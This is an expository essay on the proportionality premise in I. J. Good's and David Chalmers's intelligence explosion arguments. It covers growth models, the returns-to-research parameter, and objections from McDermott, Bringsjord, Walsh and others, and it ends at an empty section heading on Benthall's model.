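# The proportionality premise of the intelligence explosion argument and its recasting as a returns-to-research parameter

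## The intelligence explosion argument and where the premise enters

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which an artificial intelligence (AI) designs a more capable successor, that successor does the same, and so on until machine intelligence is far beyond the human level. The argument for it dates from the 1960s. It depends on the assumption that increasing a system's intelligence improves its ability to design intelligent systems by at least as large a factor. This is the proportionality premise, which the philosopher David Chalmers named the "proportionality thesis" in 2010.

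Until recently, the argument concerned machines that nobody knew how to build. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) report in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that AI systems now write most new code at the leading AI companies, and they take seriously the possibility that automated research will compress years of progress into months. Whether it would do so depends on how much each improvement in AI adds to the next.

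### I. J. Good's argument

The statistician I. J. Good sketched the idea in a short essay, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962), before giving it its famous form. He reasoned that if engineers could build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, they could probably build one with that of a baby at many times the expense, and one with that of a baby Newton for a small percentage more. They could then educate the machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. Good expected an "explosive development in science" at that stage, by which he meant development far faster than any science had yet seen.

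Later writers quote the version of the argument in Good (1965). *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human, however clever. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

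Good also answered B. V. Bowden, who had argued on British television that a machine only as intelligent as a person would not be worth building, because people can already produce human brains more easily in the usual way. Good agreed that a machine of ordinary human intelligence would be uneconomical, but thought it fairly probable that doubling the cost would produce an ultraintelligent one. He offered no evidence for this guess about how much intelligence a given outlay buys.

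The main argument has a similar gap. It gives a reason to think that a machine better than people at everything is also better at designing machines. But it does not establish how much better each new machine is than the last, and the outcome depends on that amount. Suppose the first machine is 10 percent more intelligent than its human designers, the second is 5 percent more intelligent than the first, the third is 2.5 percent more intelligent than the second, and the gains keep halving. Every machine designs one more intelligent than itself, as Good supposed, but none is ever more than about 21 percent more intelligent than the human designers.

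Good considered that machines might run into a ceiling, but in the 1962 essay he called it "odds on" that none exists. The halving series stalls even if there is no ceiling on intelligence, because the designers get too little out of each gain.

### Chalmers's three premises

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, rewrote Good's reasoning as a formal argument, so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to name the step that fails. Three definitions come first. "AI" is artificial intelligence at least as intelligent as an average human. "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The premises are then:

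1. AI will exist before long.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after.

Chalmers uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades, so his argument requires much less speed than most predictions of an explosion. Each premise also includes the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a ban, a shortage of resources, or a lack of interest. Diminishing returns are not defeaters in this sense, because they limit the capacity itself. Each generation may gain less than the one before even if the systems are trying as hard as they can.

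Chalmers defends the first premise on the grounds that the brain appears to be a machine that people could eventually emulate, and that blind evolution has already produced human-level intelligence once. For the second premise, he argues that people will probably reach AI by a method they can extend, such as machine learning, and that extending it a little will give AI+. Neither premise requires improvement to continue for long. When a critic doubted that any method can be extended without limit, Chalmers (2012) replied in *The Singularity: A Reply* that a small, finite extension is enough to get from AI to AI+.

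The third premise is different because the distance from the best human to AI++ is too large for a single step. Chalmers therefore uses a chain of systems. The first AI+ system is AI₁, its creator is AI₀, and the difference in intelligence between them counts as one significant step. AI₁ creates AI₂, AI₂ creates AI₃, and so on, each at least one significant step above its creator, until enough steps add up to superintelligence. The argument works only if every system that is significantly more intelligent than its creator can also build something significantly more intelligent than its creator could have built. The argument relies here on the proportionality premise that an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems.

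Chalmers called this the "most crucial assumption in the argument", and the halving series above is his example of how it might fail. He said it might also fail if intelligence correlates poorly with design ability, because a more intelligent system might then not be a better designer.

### Intelligence, speed and numbers

A workforce of AI researchers could improve by becoming more intelligent, thinking faster, or growing in number, and discussions of the explosion often conflate these. Chalmers stipulates that a gain in speed alone is not a gain in intelligence, and treats the "speed explosion" as a separate argument.

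He traces that argument to Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*. Suppose that computing speed doubles with every two years of research, and that AI systems running on those computers take over the research. After the first doubling they think twice as fast, so the next two years' worth of work takes them one year. The doubling after that takes six months, the next takes three, and so on, so that infinitely many doublings take four years in total. In this scenario, the AI systems get faster but not smarter. It also assumes that each doubling needs the same amount of work, whereas Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, notes that chip progress has demanded ever more labour and capital.

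Solomonoff also discussed a fast-growing population of artificial researchers, which Chalmers calls a "population explosion". Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough computing power to run some 20 million AI researchers, with a margin of about ten times either way. That computing power could generate on the order of 10 trillion tokens a day, a token being the fragment of text that a language model produces at each step. In a benchmark of AI research tasks, models used about 500,000 tokens on runs of up to eight hours, roughly a researcher's working day. The estimate assumes AI that matches human experts and costs no more to run than today's systems, but it doesn't require any single system to be more intelligent than a human expert.

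Much of the recent argument is about quantity in this sense. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) bases its case for rapid technological progress on the total amount of cognitive labour, which it estimates is growing more than 500 times faster for AI than for humans. Ord observes that economic models of the feedback loop often track how much an AI system costs to run, and suggests "efficiency explosion" or "labour explosion" as a better name for what they describe. If a software improvement halves the computing power a model needs, its owner can run twice as many copies, but each copy gives the same answers as before.

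The three can still work together. Ord regards the labour models as something like a lower bound, since AI researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent whenever that was more effective. Chalmers thinks that even with diminishing returns to intelligence, a limited gain in intelligence and a large gain in speed would produce some of the effects of an explosion. But an argument for the effects of more or faster researchers does not by itself establish the proportionality premise, which is about more intelligent ones.

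### Linear, exponential and hyperbolic growth

"Explosion" refers to a pattern of growth, and growth patterns differ in what stays constant. Absolute growth is the amount a quantity gains in a given time. Proportional growth is that amount divided by the quantity's level at the start of that time. A gain of 20 is proportional growth of 20 percent from a level of 100, but 10 percent from a level of 200. The table shows three quantities that start at 100 and gain 20 in the first year.

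| Year | Linear | Exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| 2 | 140 | 144 | 150 |
| 3 | 160 | 173 | 200 |
| 4 | 180 | 207 | 300 |
| 5 | 200 | 249 | 600 |
| 6 | 220 | 299 | no finite value |

Under linear growth the quantity gains 20 every year, so its percentage growth rate falls from 20 percent in the first year to 11 percent in the fifth. Under exponential growth the rate stays at 20 percent and the yearly gain gets larger. Under hyperbolic growth the rate rises, here from 20 percent to 25, 33, 50 and 100 percent. The linear quantity takes five years to double and another ten to double again. The exponential quantity doubles about every 3.8 years. The hyperbolic quantity doubles in three years, then in eighteen months, then in nine months, and passes every finite level before year 6.

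All three kinds of growth follow from the equation dA/dt = kAᵖ, where A is the level, dA/dt is its rate of increase, k is a constant, and the exponent p sets how strongly the level feeds back into its own growth. Growth is linear if p is 0, exponential if p is 1, and hyperbolic if p is above 1. The hyperbolic column in the table uses p = 2.

In an example from AI itself, Chan and colleagues use estimates from the history of three subfields to calculate that each doubling of software quality would take about 76 percent as long as the one before, assuming that AI does all the research and meets no other bottleneck. With a first doubling of 4.5 months, progress would be ten times faster after about a year and a half. If this pattern continued forever, all the remaining doublings would fit into the few weeks after that. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that this is impossible, because some problems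 have to be solved in sequence and hardware can only run so fast. Ord doubts that anyone in the field believes progress would actually become infinite. The claim is that a hyperbola might fit a substantial stretch of the path better than an exponential does, before some limit takes over. He also shows that growth can outpace every exponential without becoming infinite in finite time, so a rising growth rate does not by itself prove that growth is hyperbolic.

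The pattern also depends on the measure. Chess programs' Elo ratings have risen roughly linearly, so people often describe the programs as improving linearly. But Elo is a logarithm of a more basic measure of strength that gives the odds of winning directly, and on that measure the same programs have improved exponentially. Chalmers admits that if his own argument succeeds on one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on some rescaled measure, perhaps a logarithmic one. He therefore allows only measures that agree well enough with intuitive judgements of intelligence. That is reasonable, but intuition is a poor guide to whether one system is 10 or 20 percent more intelligent than another.

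The proportionality premise also does not determine how quickly intelligence grows in calendar time, because it does not specify how long each generation takes. If every generation is 10 percent more intelligent than the last, intelligence grows exponentially with the number of generations, and a hundredfold increase takes 49 of them. At one year per generation, that is about half a century. If the first generation takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, all 49 take less than two years.

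### The question in dispute

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that the hypothesis of a runaway rise in machine intelligence rests on "scientifically implausible growth assumptions", and that the defences by Chalmers and the philosopher Nick Bostrom do not overcome the case for scepticism. Like Good and Chalmers, Thorstad takes the growing quantity to be the general intelligence of artificial agents.

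People who build quantitative models instead replaced the premise with a number, r, which measures the returns to software research. It is the number of times the quality of AI software doubles when the total research effort behind it doubles once. In the simplest of these models, progress on fixed hardware accelerates if r is above 1 and fades if it is below. The Google DeepMind paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes returns high enough for hyperbolic growth as plausible but the evidence for them as inconclusive.

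Whether recasting the premise as a parameter, r, meets the criticism is disputed. The parameter has an advantage over the bare premise because data could show that r is too low for an intelligence explosion. But r relates software to research effort, while the premise relates intelligence to the ability to design it. A critic could accept an estimate of r above 1 and still ask why better software would be a proportionally better designer.

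## What the proportionality premise says exactly

Chalmers's version of the premise is that increases in intelligence "always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems". He uses it in two arguments. One is an induction, a proof that something holds for every member of a series because it holds for the first and carries over from each member to the next. The other reaches the same conclusion without using the concept of intelligence and is more exact about what "proportionate" means.

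### The induction

The induction runs along the chain that starts with AI₀ and its creation AI₁, the first AI+. Chalmers writes δ, the Greek letter delta, for the difference in intelligence between those two, and one system is "significantly" more intelligent than another if it leads by at least δ. Each later system, AIₙ₊₁, is one that AIₙ creates and that is significantly more intelligent than AIₙ. The premises are:

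- (i) If AI+ exists, then AI₁ exists.
- (ii) For every n above 0, if AIₙ exists then, absent defeaters, AIₙ₊₁ will exist.
- (iii) If AIₙ exists for every n, then AI++ (superintelligence) will exist.

So if there is AI+, there will be AI++, absent defeaters.

Premise (i) is true by definition, and (iii) is plausible as long as enough steps of δ add up to superintelligence. The argument depends mostly on (ii), which Chalmers derives from three claims. Two are matters of definition: every system in the chain is more intelligent than its creator, and a system uses its capacity to create others unless a defeater prevents it. The third, the proportionality premise, is that if AIₙ is significantly more intelligent than AIₙ₋₁, then it can create a system significantly more intelligent than any that AIₙ₋₁ can create.

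Suppose human designers score 100 on some scale of intelligence and AI₁ scores 110, so δ is 10 points. People can create systems that score at least 110, since they created AI₁. AI₁ is 10 points ahead of them, so by the premise it can create a system at least 10 points ahead of the best they can create, which means one that scores at least 120. Absent defeaters, it does so, and the result is AI₂. The same reasoning leads from AI₂ to a system at 130, and so on.

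The premise sets a minimum size for each gain, which Good's argument does not. If AI₁ can build nothing better than 115, the chain ends at AI₁ in Chalmers's sense, because a system at 115 doesn't exceed AI₁ by δ and so doesn't count as AI₂. Shrinking gains therefore make (ii) false but don't affect (iii).

The numbers are ambiguous, though, because a lead of 10 points is 10 percent the first time, 9.1 percent the next and 8.3 percent after that. Chalmers notes that a critic could accept any number of increases of δ and deny that they ever add up to superintelligence. He fixes this by making δ a ratio and defining superintelligence as a fixed multiple of human intelligence, such as 100 times. Each system in the chain is then at least 1.1 times as intelligent as its creator, and his formal version uses "proportionate" in this sense.

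### The version without intelligence

Some people deny that intelligence is a single thing, and others doubt that a concept fitted to humans applies to machines. Chalmers answers that the argument can do without it. It requires only some cognitive capacity G that feeds its own growth, and a capacity H that people care about and that rises along with G. He suggests programming ability for G and some specific kind of reasoning for H. His definitions, slightly simplified, are these:

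- G(a) is a positive number that measures how much of the capacity system a has.
- G′(a) is the highest value of G among all the systems that a can create.
- G **strictly tracks** H if, whenever G(a) > G(b), H(a)/H(b) ≥ G(a)/G(b).
- G **loosely tracks** H if, for every level of H, there is a level of G above which every system exceeds that level of H.
- G is **self-amplifying** relative to a if G′(a) > G(a) and G strictly tracks G′ in all systems downstream from a, meaning those that a sequence of designers with ever higher G creates, starting from a.

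The proportionality premise requires that G strictly track G′, meaning that G′(a)/G′(b) ≥ G(a)/G(b) whenever a is the better designer. For example, a designer twice as good as another can create a system at least twice as good.

Now let AI₀ be humanity. If G is self-amplifying relative to us, people can create a system AI₁ with more of G than they have. Let δ be the ratio G(AI₁)/G(AI₀), which is above 1. Then:

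G′(AI₁) ≥ δ × G′(AI₀) ≥ δ × G(AI₁)

The left-hand inequality is the premise. The right-hand one holds because people created AI₁, so the best they can create is at least as good as AI₁. AI₁ can therefore create an AI₂ with at least δ times its own G, and after n generations G(AIₙ) is at least δⁿ × G(AI₀). Since δ is greater than 1, this lower bound exceeds any finite level as n grows.

Proportionality alone does not produce growth, so the condition G′(a) > G(a) is also needed. Suppose a designer at level 100 can create nothing better than level 80, and a designer at level 200 nothing better than level 160. Doubling the designer's level doubles the product's, as the premise requires, but every generation is 20 percent worse than its creator. Levels rise from one generation to the next only if the first designers can already create something better than themselves.

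The argument needs only the looser link for H. If superhuman levels of H require a thousandfold increase in G instead of a hundredfold one, gains of 10 percent per generation reach them in 73 generations instead of 49. The systems that design well don't need to have H themselves, as long as they can create systems that do. Chalmers doubts that better designers will be happier, for example, but finds it somewhat more plausible that they will be better at creating happy systems.

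In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) study a relation similar to the one between G and G′. They ask how much a one-unit increase in a model's capabilities raises the capabilities of the next generation.

### Chains that climb and chains that stall

The table follows three chains that start at 100 and gain 10 percent in the first generation.

| Generation | 10 percent every time | 10 points every time | 10, 5, 2.5 percent and so on |
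|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 110 | 110 | 110 |
| 2 | 121 | 120 | 115.5 |
| 3 | 133 | 130 | 118.4 |
| 4 | 146 | 140 | 119.9 |
| 5 | 161 | 150 | 120.6 |
| 10 | 259 | 200 | 121.3 |
| 49 | 10,672 | 590 | 121.4 |

With steady gains of 10 percent, the level after n generations is 100 × 1.1ⁿ. A hundredfold increase requires 1.1ⁿ to reach 100. Solving for n gives log 100 / log 1.1, or about 48.3, so the 49th generation is the first to exceed a hundredfold increase.

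If the percentage gain halves with each generation, the level is 100 × 1.1 × 1.05 × 1.025 and so on, which converges to about 121.4. The first four generations account for almost all of the increase. The premise already fails for AI₁, because AI₁ is 10 percent better than its human designers, but the best system it can create, at 115.5, is only 5 percent better than the best system they can create, at 110.

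The chain that gains 10 points each time also violates the strict form of the premise, since its percentage gains keep falling. Yet it passes every finite level, and reaches a hundredfold increase after 990 generations, so unlimited growth does not require the premise. Ord makes the general point that a chain can grow without bound while each gain is smaller than the last, as long as the gains do not shrink too fast. Such growth may be too slow to matter in practice. If the nth gain is 10 percent divided by n (10 percent, 5, 3.3, 2.5 and so on), the chain has no ceiling, but a hundredfold increase takes about 60 billion billion generations.

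### Dependence on the measure

All these percentages assume a scale, and the premise can hold on one scale and fail on another. Suppose one designer scores 100 and another 10,000, and each can create a system 10 percent better than itself. Their best products then score 110 and 11,000. The better designer is 100 times as good and so is its product, so the premise holds. On a base-10 logarithmic scale, the same four systems have different scores: 2 and 4 for the designers, and about 2.04 and 4.04 for their products. The better designer is now twice as good as the other, but its product is only 1.98 times as good, so the premise fails.

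Rescaling can also create an apparent explosion. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, considers chess, where perfect play exists in theory. Suppose perfect play scores 1 and programs improve steadily from 0 until they reach it. There is no explosion on this scale. But if each score I is replaced with 1/(1 − I), a program at 0.9 gets 10, a program at 0.99 gets 100, and the new score goes to infinity as the program approaches perfect play. Hutter thinks the original scale is more plausible, because a program that scores 0.001 more than another on it is only slightly more intelligent.

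The chain that stalls at 121.4 also satisfies the premise under a different measure. Its distance from the ceiling roughly halves with each generation, so 1 divided by that distance roughly doubles.

Chalmers's restriction to scales that match intuitive judgements would exclude a measure as contrived as this one. It is less help in choosing between a measure and its logarithm. Chess players' Elo ratings, for example, are on a logarithmic scale of their winning odds. Both are natural measures of strength, and the premise can hold for the odds but fail for the ratings.

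Part of the conclusion depends less on the choice of measure than the premise does. Ord calls two measures "similar" if unbounded growth on either implies unbounded growth on the other. A quantity and its logarithm are similar in this sense, so either can be used to determine whether a chain passes every finite level. A measure with a ceiling and a measure without one are not similar. In Ord's example, a system makes mistakes ever more rarely, so the average time between mistakes goes to infinity while the percentage of correct answers only approaches 100. An infinite average time between mistakes would mean perfect reliability on one kind of task, but the system might still lack other abilities altogether.

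### How the premise might fail

Chalmers mentions three ways the premise might fail: intelligence may have an upper limit, its returns may diminish, or it may correlate poorly with the ability to design. He later discusses three overlapping "structural obstacles", or reasons why no capacity would amplify itself as the argument requires.

One obstacle is a limit in "intelligence space", the range of possible minds. If G has a maximum, no designer can create a system above it, and strict tracking must fail somewhere below it. Hutter describes a formal measure that has such a maximum. It scores an agent between 0 and 1 by its expected performance across all the environments it might face, with more weight on the simpler ones. An idealised agent called AIXI has the highest possible score, although no computer could run it. Gains of 10 percent cannot continue forever on this scale, but a system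 that starts at 0.01 has room for 48 of them. How much the limit matters depends on how close humans are to it. Hutter doubts that people are near the top but cannot rule it out. Chalmers thinks this is unlikely because it would be surprising if evolution had recently come close to an upper bound.

Another obstacle is a failure to take off. People may be unable to create minds better than their own, even if such minds are possible. In the formal version, G′(AI₀) is then no higher than G(AI₀), and the chain never starts. Chalmers replies that people can already write programs, will probably be able to emulate physical systems such as brains, and can probably improve on what they emulate.

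Diminishing returns are "perhaps the most serious structural obstacle", in his view. This is the case in which the chain starts and then stalls.

In the version without intelligence, the possibility that intelligence is a poor guide to design ability matters at a different step. One can choose programming ability as G and avoid any assumption about how programming relates to general intelligence, but one must later link G to whatever H people care about. A chain of ever better programmers might gain little ability to solve scientific or social problems. Chalmers calls this a correlation obstacle. He considers the strength of such correlations an open question, though he suspects that there are enough of them to make any explosion interesting.

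He considers these obstacles less serious than the possibility that people or machines will choose not to build successors, or that circumstances will stop them. Either would be a defeater, but the premise could still be true.

### Weaker versions

A claim about all possible minds at every level of intelligence would be very hard to defend. Chalmers does not need one that broad, and he offers several ways to weaken the premise.

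The premise can apply to a restricted class of systems, such as those with a certain architecture. People must then be able to create an AI+ in that class, and each member must be able to create a successor that also belongs to it. In his later reply to critics, Chalmers builds this restriction into the premise, which then says that within a certain class, an increase of δ in a designer's intelligence yields an increase of δ in the intelligence of the systems it can create.

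That wording also fixes a single value of δ, so it requires only that the step from AI₀ to AI₁ be repeatable, whether or not larger or smaller steps are.

The chain can also be finite. Chalmers suggests 100 generations as an illustration. If superintelligence means a hundredfold increase in intelligence, 100 generations are enough if each gains a little under 5 percent. With gains of 1 percent, it would take 463 generations. This version therefore allows an upper limit on intelligence if the limit is high enough.

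He adds that two capacities might amplify themselves jointly, with high levels of both leading to higher levels of each, so G does not have to do so alone. The chain could also start with a system much less intelligent than people, if that system could improve itself or design something significantly better, although he thinks the case for such systems is less clear.

Each of these changes makes the premise more likely to be true but harder to test. A critic can refute the full premise by finding one pair of designers for which it fails, but refuting the restricted premise requires showing that no class of systems satisfies it for long enough. A defender who wants to establish the restricted premise has to say which class does.

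### The case Chalmers makes for it

Chalmers claims only "some plausibility" for proportionality, and only on an intuitive measure of intelligence. He gives two reasons why returns might even increase. First, a 10 percent gain in the relevant abilities would probably lead to many intellectual breakthroughs, which could make the next generation's gain significantly larger than 10 percent. Second, small differences in design ability among humans seem to have large effects. His example is Alan Turing, who designed a computer, whereas an average person would have designed nothing of importance. Thorstad objects that the Turing example is a single observation from the very early history of computing, and that it conflates intelligence with the ability to design.

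Chalmers also considers whether gradual improvement might end at a local maximum, a design that no small change can improve even though much better designs exist. He thinks this unlikely because minds can vary in an enormous number of respects, which leaves many possible ways to improve. Designers can also use "hill-leaping", which means recognising a promising but distant design and going straight to it without passing through slightly better ones first.

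Chalmers later reported a parody of Good's argument from a teacher in one of his audiences. Suppose that people could train a superteacher, better at every teaching activity than any existing teacher. Training teachers is one of those activities, so a superteacher could train even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. The argument has the same form as Good's, but few people would expect this result. Chalmers doubts that proportionality holds for teaching, since a teacher who is 10 percent better may not produce pupils who are 10 percent better teachers, and the capacity of the human brain may impose diminishing returns. A defender of the intelligence explosion can reply that designing AI is different. That may be right, but the defender has to support it with facts about AI design rather than the form of the argument.

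In his reply to the 26 commentaries on the original paper, Chalmers wrote that he was mildly disappointed that none of them had focused on the proportionality thesis. He thought the success of his arguments might depend largely on that thesis and on the structure of intelligence space.

### The missing time variable

Like the original premise, the formal version doesn't specify how much calendar time each generation takes. G′(a) is the same whether system a needs a week or a century to create its best system. Thorstad describes Chalmers as modelling the explosion with exponential growth, but in calendar time this is accurate only if every generation takes equally long.

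Chalmers adds a separate assumption to argue that superintelligence will come soon after AI+. He assumes that AI+ systems will run on hardware much faster than the human brain, so the later steps will probably take much less time than the step from humans to AI+. He also describes a scenario in which a machine spends two years of its own thinking time on a successor that is 10 percent more intelligent and twice as fast, and every successor does the same. The proportionality premise accounts for the 10 percent gains in intelligence, while the doubling of speed would fit infinitely many generations into four calendar years if physics allowed it.

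The line between speed and intelligence is not always clear. Hutter asks whether a program is more intelligent than another if it gives exactly the same answers faster. One might say no, but many AI algorithms produce better answers with more computing power, so extra speed can lead to better decisions. Chalmers agrees that the boundary is hard to draw. He imagines a being that achieves in one second what hundreds of geniuses achieved in five years on the Manhattan Project, and says it would be many levels beyond us even if its advantage came only from speed and numbers. He proposes separating improvements in speed from improvements in algorithms, and stipulating which of them count as intelligence.

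Ord supplies the missing variable by giving each generation a duration, which he calls the generation time. It varies greatly with what the designers are improving. A new method of making chips can take decades, a better way of training a model takes months, and a change to the software around a model may take seconds. Ord thinks generation times are very unlikely to shrink to zero, because some steps will always need a minimum amount of time. If no generation can take less than a month, steady gains of 10 percent per generation produce at most exponential growth, and the 49 generations needed for a hundredfold increase take at least four years.

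## What the first academic critics attacked

The *Journal of Consciousness Studies* published a symposium on Chalmers's paper in 2012, with 26 contributions from philosophers, AI researchers and others. In his reply, Chalmers counted about seven as wholly sceptical of an intelligence explosion and three as mildly so. Most of the rest were sympathetic.

Chalmers had tried to make sceptics name the premise they rejected, and he judged that this had only partly worked. Of the seven wholehearted sceptics, the AI researcher Drew McDermott, the philosopher Selmer Bringsjord and the cultural theorist Arkady Plotnitsky engaged the argument in detail. In his view, the other four, Igor Aleksander, Susan Greenfield, Francis Heylighen and Chris Nunn, did not. The mild sceptics were Daniel Dennett, Robin Hanson and Jesse Prinz. *Introduction* (Awret, 2012), the guest editor's overview, also matches several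 critics to premises, and the table combines its account with Chalmers's.

| Critic | Premise denied | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Greenfield | 1 (AI will exist) | The brain is not a computer, and AI would lack understanding |
| Heylighen | 1 | Intelligence depends on a body and its surroundings |
| Nunn | 1, by implication | AI would lack human culture |
| Plotnitsky | 1 | Brains and evolution are too complex to reproduce soon |
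| Aleksander | 1 and 3 | Designers would need complete self-knowledge, and returns may diminish |
| McDermott | 2 (AI leads to AI+) and 3 (AI+ leads to AI++) | No method extends without limit, and shrinking gains reach a ceiling |
| Bringsjord | 3, and secondarily 1 | Ordinary computers cannot create a more powerful class of machine |
| Hanson | None | The conclusion is too weak to matter |
| Dennett | None | Any human measure of intelligence is biased towards humans |
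| Prinz | None | A catastrophe will probably come first |

Most of the sceptics doubted the argument's first premise, that human-level AI would exist. Chalmers replied that AI could have a body and live among other intelligent systems, and that his argument works just as well if "intelligence" means understanding. Objections to this premise have no bearing on how much each generation of AI would add to the next.

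Bringsjord's objection comes from computability theory, which classifies machines by the problems they can solve given unlimited time. He argued that an ordinary computer can never create a machine of a higher class, so ordinary AI can never lead to superintelligence. Chalmers answered that mice, apes, average people and Einstein may all belong to the same class, so a machine could far surpass humans without leaving it. This seems right, since superintelligence in Chalmers's sense does not require solving problems that no computer can solve. *Belief in The Singularity is Fideistic* (Bringsjord and Bringsjord, 2011) argues that neither reasoning nor observation supports belief in the Singularity, so those who hold it rely on faith. That is too harsh on the argument as a whole, but it has some force against the proportionality premise, for which Chalmers had offered little beyond intuition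 and the example of Turing.

Hanson, an economist, thought superintelligence would arrive even without machines that design better machines. IQ scores have risen by about three points per decade, and culture has added further abilities. Chalmers replied that this rate would add only 90 points in 300 years, which might produce AI+ levels of intelligence but not AI++. Awret reports that Hanson also wanted to track what people and machines achieve together, rather than the intelligence of individual systems. Dennett's only concrete objection to the argument was a concern about human-centred measures. Chalmers answered that such a measure would at least capture something people care about.

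### McDermott's shrinking increments

McDermott came closer to attacking the proportionality premise. According to Chalmers, he objected that the argument is unsound because a series of increases, each exponentially smaller than the last, reaches a limit. Each system in an endless series could improve on its creator without any of them becoming superintelligent.

Chalmers replied that McDermott had overlooked the definition of AIₙ₊₁, which requires a system to exceed its creator by at least a fixed positive amount, δ. A chain with ever smaller steps is therefore not the one in the argument.

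This reply works only if McDermott meant that the conclusion does not follow from the premises. With a fixed δ, it does follow. But a sound argument also needs true premises, and a definition cannot make the relevant premise true. Suppose someone defines a sequence of sprinters in which each runs 100 metres at least a tenth of a second faster than the one before. The sequence still ends, because eventually nobody is fast enough to be the next member. Similarly, the definition of AIₙ₊₁ sets a standard for the next system but does not guarantee that anyone can build it.

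Chalmers acknowledged that one could still question the premise that each AIₙ will be followed by an AIₙ₊₁. He added, correctly, that McDermott's formal point gives no reason to do so, since the mathematics of series shows that a chain might stall but not that gains in AI design are of the kind that stall. Chalmers (2010) had himself used halving gains as an example of how proportionality could fail. He and McDermott therefore agreed about the mathematics but still disputed how large the gains would be, and neither had measurements of them.

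McDermott also attacked the idea of "extendible methods", which are ways of building AI that people can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. He doubted that direct programming, machine learning or artificial evolution would qualify. He thought better hardware was not guaranteed either, because breakthroughs in its design are unpredictable. A companion report, McDermott (2012), informally states a theorem that no method is extendible in Chalmers's sense unless P = NP. P = NP means that every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve, which most computer scientists think is false.

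Chalmers needed only a small extension for his second premise, and his third doesn't mention extendible methods. He expected systems to keep inventing better methods on the way to superintelligence because they would be more intelligent. This expectation is close to the proportionality premise, since it assumes that extra intelligence yields enough new methods to keep the gains from shrinking, which McDermott doubted.

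### Aleksander and the superteacher

Chalmers complained that no commentator had focused on the proportionality thesis. This is nearly accurate, though Aleksander may be a partial exception. Awret attributes to him the view that increases in intelligence may bring diminishing returns in design capacity, which directly contradicts the thesis. Chalmers replies only to Aleksander's other claims, that human-level AI is far off and that designing anything more intelligent requires a complete psychology of the human mind. He answers that people could copy a brain without understanding it, or use machine learning. That would help them reach AI, but it has no bearing on the returns in design capacity afterwards.

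At a discussion in Berkeley, a teacher raised a "superteacher" parody of Good's argument. The parody tests the proportionality thesis more directly than most of the published commentaries do. Chalmers doubts that proportionality holds for teaching. He also suggests that a teaching explosion might never start, because it is far from clear that ordinary methods can produce a superteacher.

AI design differs from teaching in some respects. Yampolskiy (2017), in *The Singularity May Be Near*, lists advantages of software over biological minds: it is easy to copy, quick to modify through its source code, and expandable with more memory and processors. These advantages weaken the comparison with pupils, whose brains have a limited capacity. But they do not show that a 10 percent better programmer finds changes that make the next program 10 percent better, so a defender of the intelligence explosion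 who cites them answers only part of the parody.

### Walsh on skill and self-improvement

In *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), the AI researcher Toby Walsh predicted superhuman AI within 30 or 40 years but doubted that its intelligence would then grow exponentially. One of his main objections, the "meta-intelligence" argument, is that believers in a singularity confuse the intelligence to do a task with the ability to improve that intelligence. Deep learning had greatly improved speech recognition, for example, but better speech recognition had not improved deep learning. People had made the improvements to deep learning themselves. Walsh added that humans find it much easier to get better at a particular task than to get better at learning in general.

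He directed this argument at Chalmers's claim that "we" will soon be able to improve the learning algorithm behind a human-level AI. That claim belongs to the second premise and concerns what people can do. The objection is stronger against the third premise, which requires the machines to do the improving.

Walsh's example from deep learning is also out of date. A speech recogniser cannot write machine-learning code, but the AI systems that leading companies now use for most of their programming can. His distinction still matters, because a system can contribute to research even if gains in its ability don't produce proportionate gains in its successor's.

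In his reply to Walsh, Yampolskiy considers this probably the strongest of Walsh's objections. He answers that a superintelligent system would by definition be better than people at everything, including AI research, and so could improve its successor up to whatever limit exists. Good made the same inference, and neither he nor Yampolskiy specifies how much improvement would follow.

Walsh argued that speed is not enough, since a dog that thinks faster still cannot play chess. The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) counters that powerful mental representations might let an AI surpass humans in the quality of its thinking as well. Yampolskiy agrees that some kinds of added speed do not amount to self-improvement. Buying more memory of a type it already has makes a system perform better but does not make it better at improving itself, though engineering a faster type of memory might.

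### Diminishing returns and rising difficulty

Unlike most of the symposium's critics, Walsh addressed returns explicitly. He observed that the usual argument for a singularity assumes each generation is better than the last by a roughly constant factor, while most AI systems so far had made easy gains early and then struggled. He wrote that if each improvement is half the size of the one before, a system never gets beyond doubling its intelligence. The limit is a doubling only if the first gain is half the starting level. If the first gain is a tenth, the gains add up to 20 percent.

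Yampolskiy replied that diminishing gains can still add up without limit, as in the harmonic series 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + .... This refutes the claim that diminishing returns always impose a ceiling, but it offers little support for an explosion, because growth of this kind can be far too slow to matter. Yampolskiy also suggested that returns are equally likely to diminish or not, because improved systems might make more valuable discoveries, but he gave no evidence that the two outcomes are equally likely.

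Walsh adds another source of diminishing returns, which Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and Mark Greaves called the "complexity brake". As scientists learn more about a natural system such as the mind, they need ever more specialised knowledge to progress further. AI systems could therefore improve exponentially at research while the problems they must solve get harder even faster. On this view, growth continues only if the systems' research ability rises faster than the difficulty of the next improvement.

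### Benthall's model and the limits of fixed hardware

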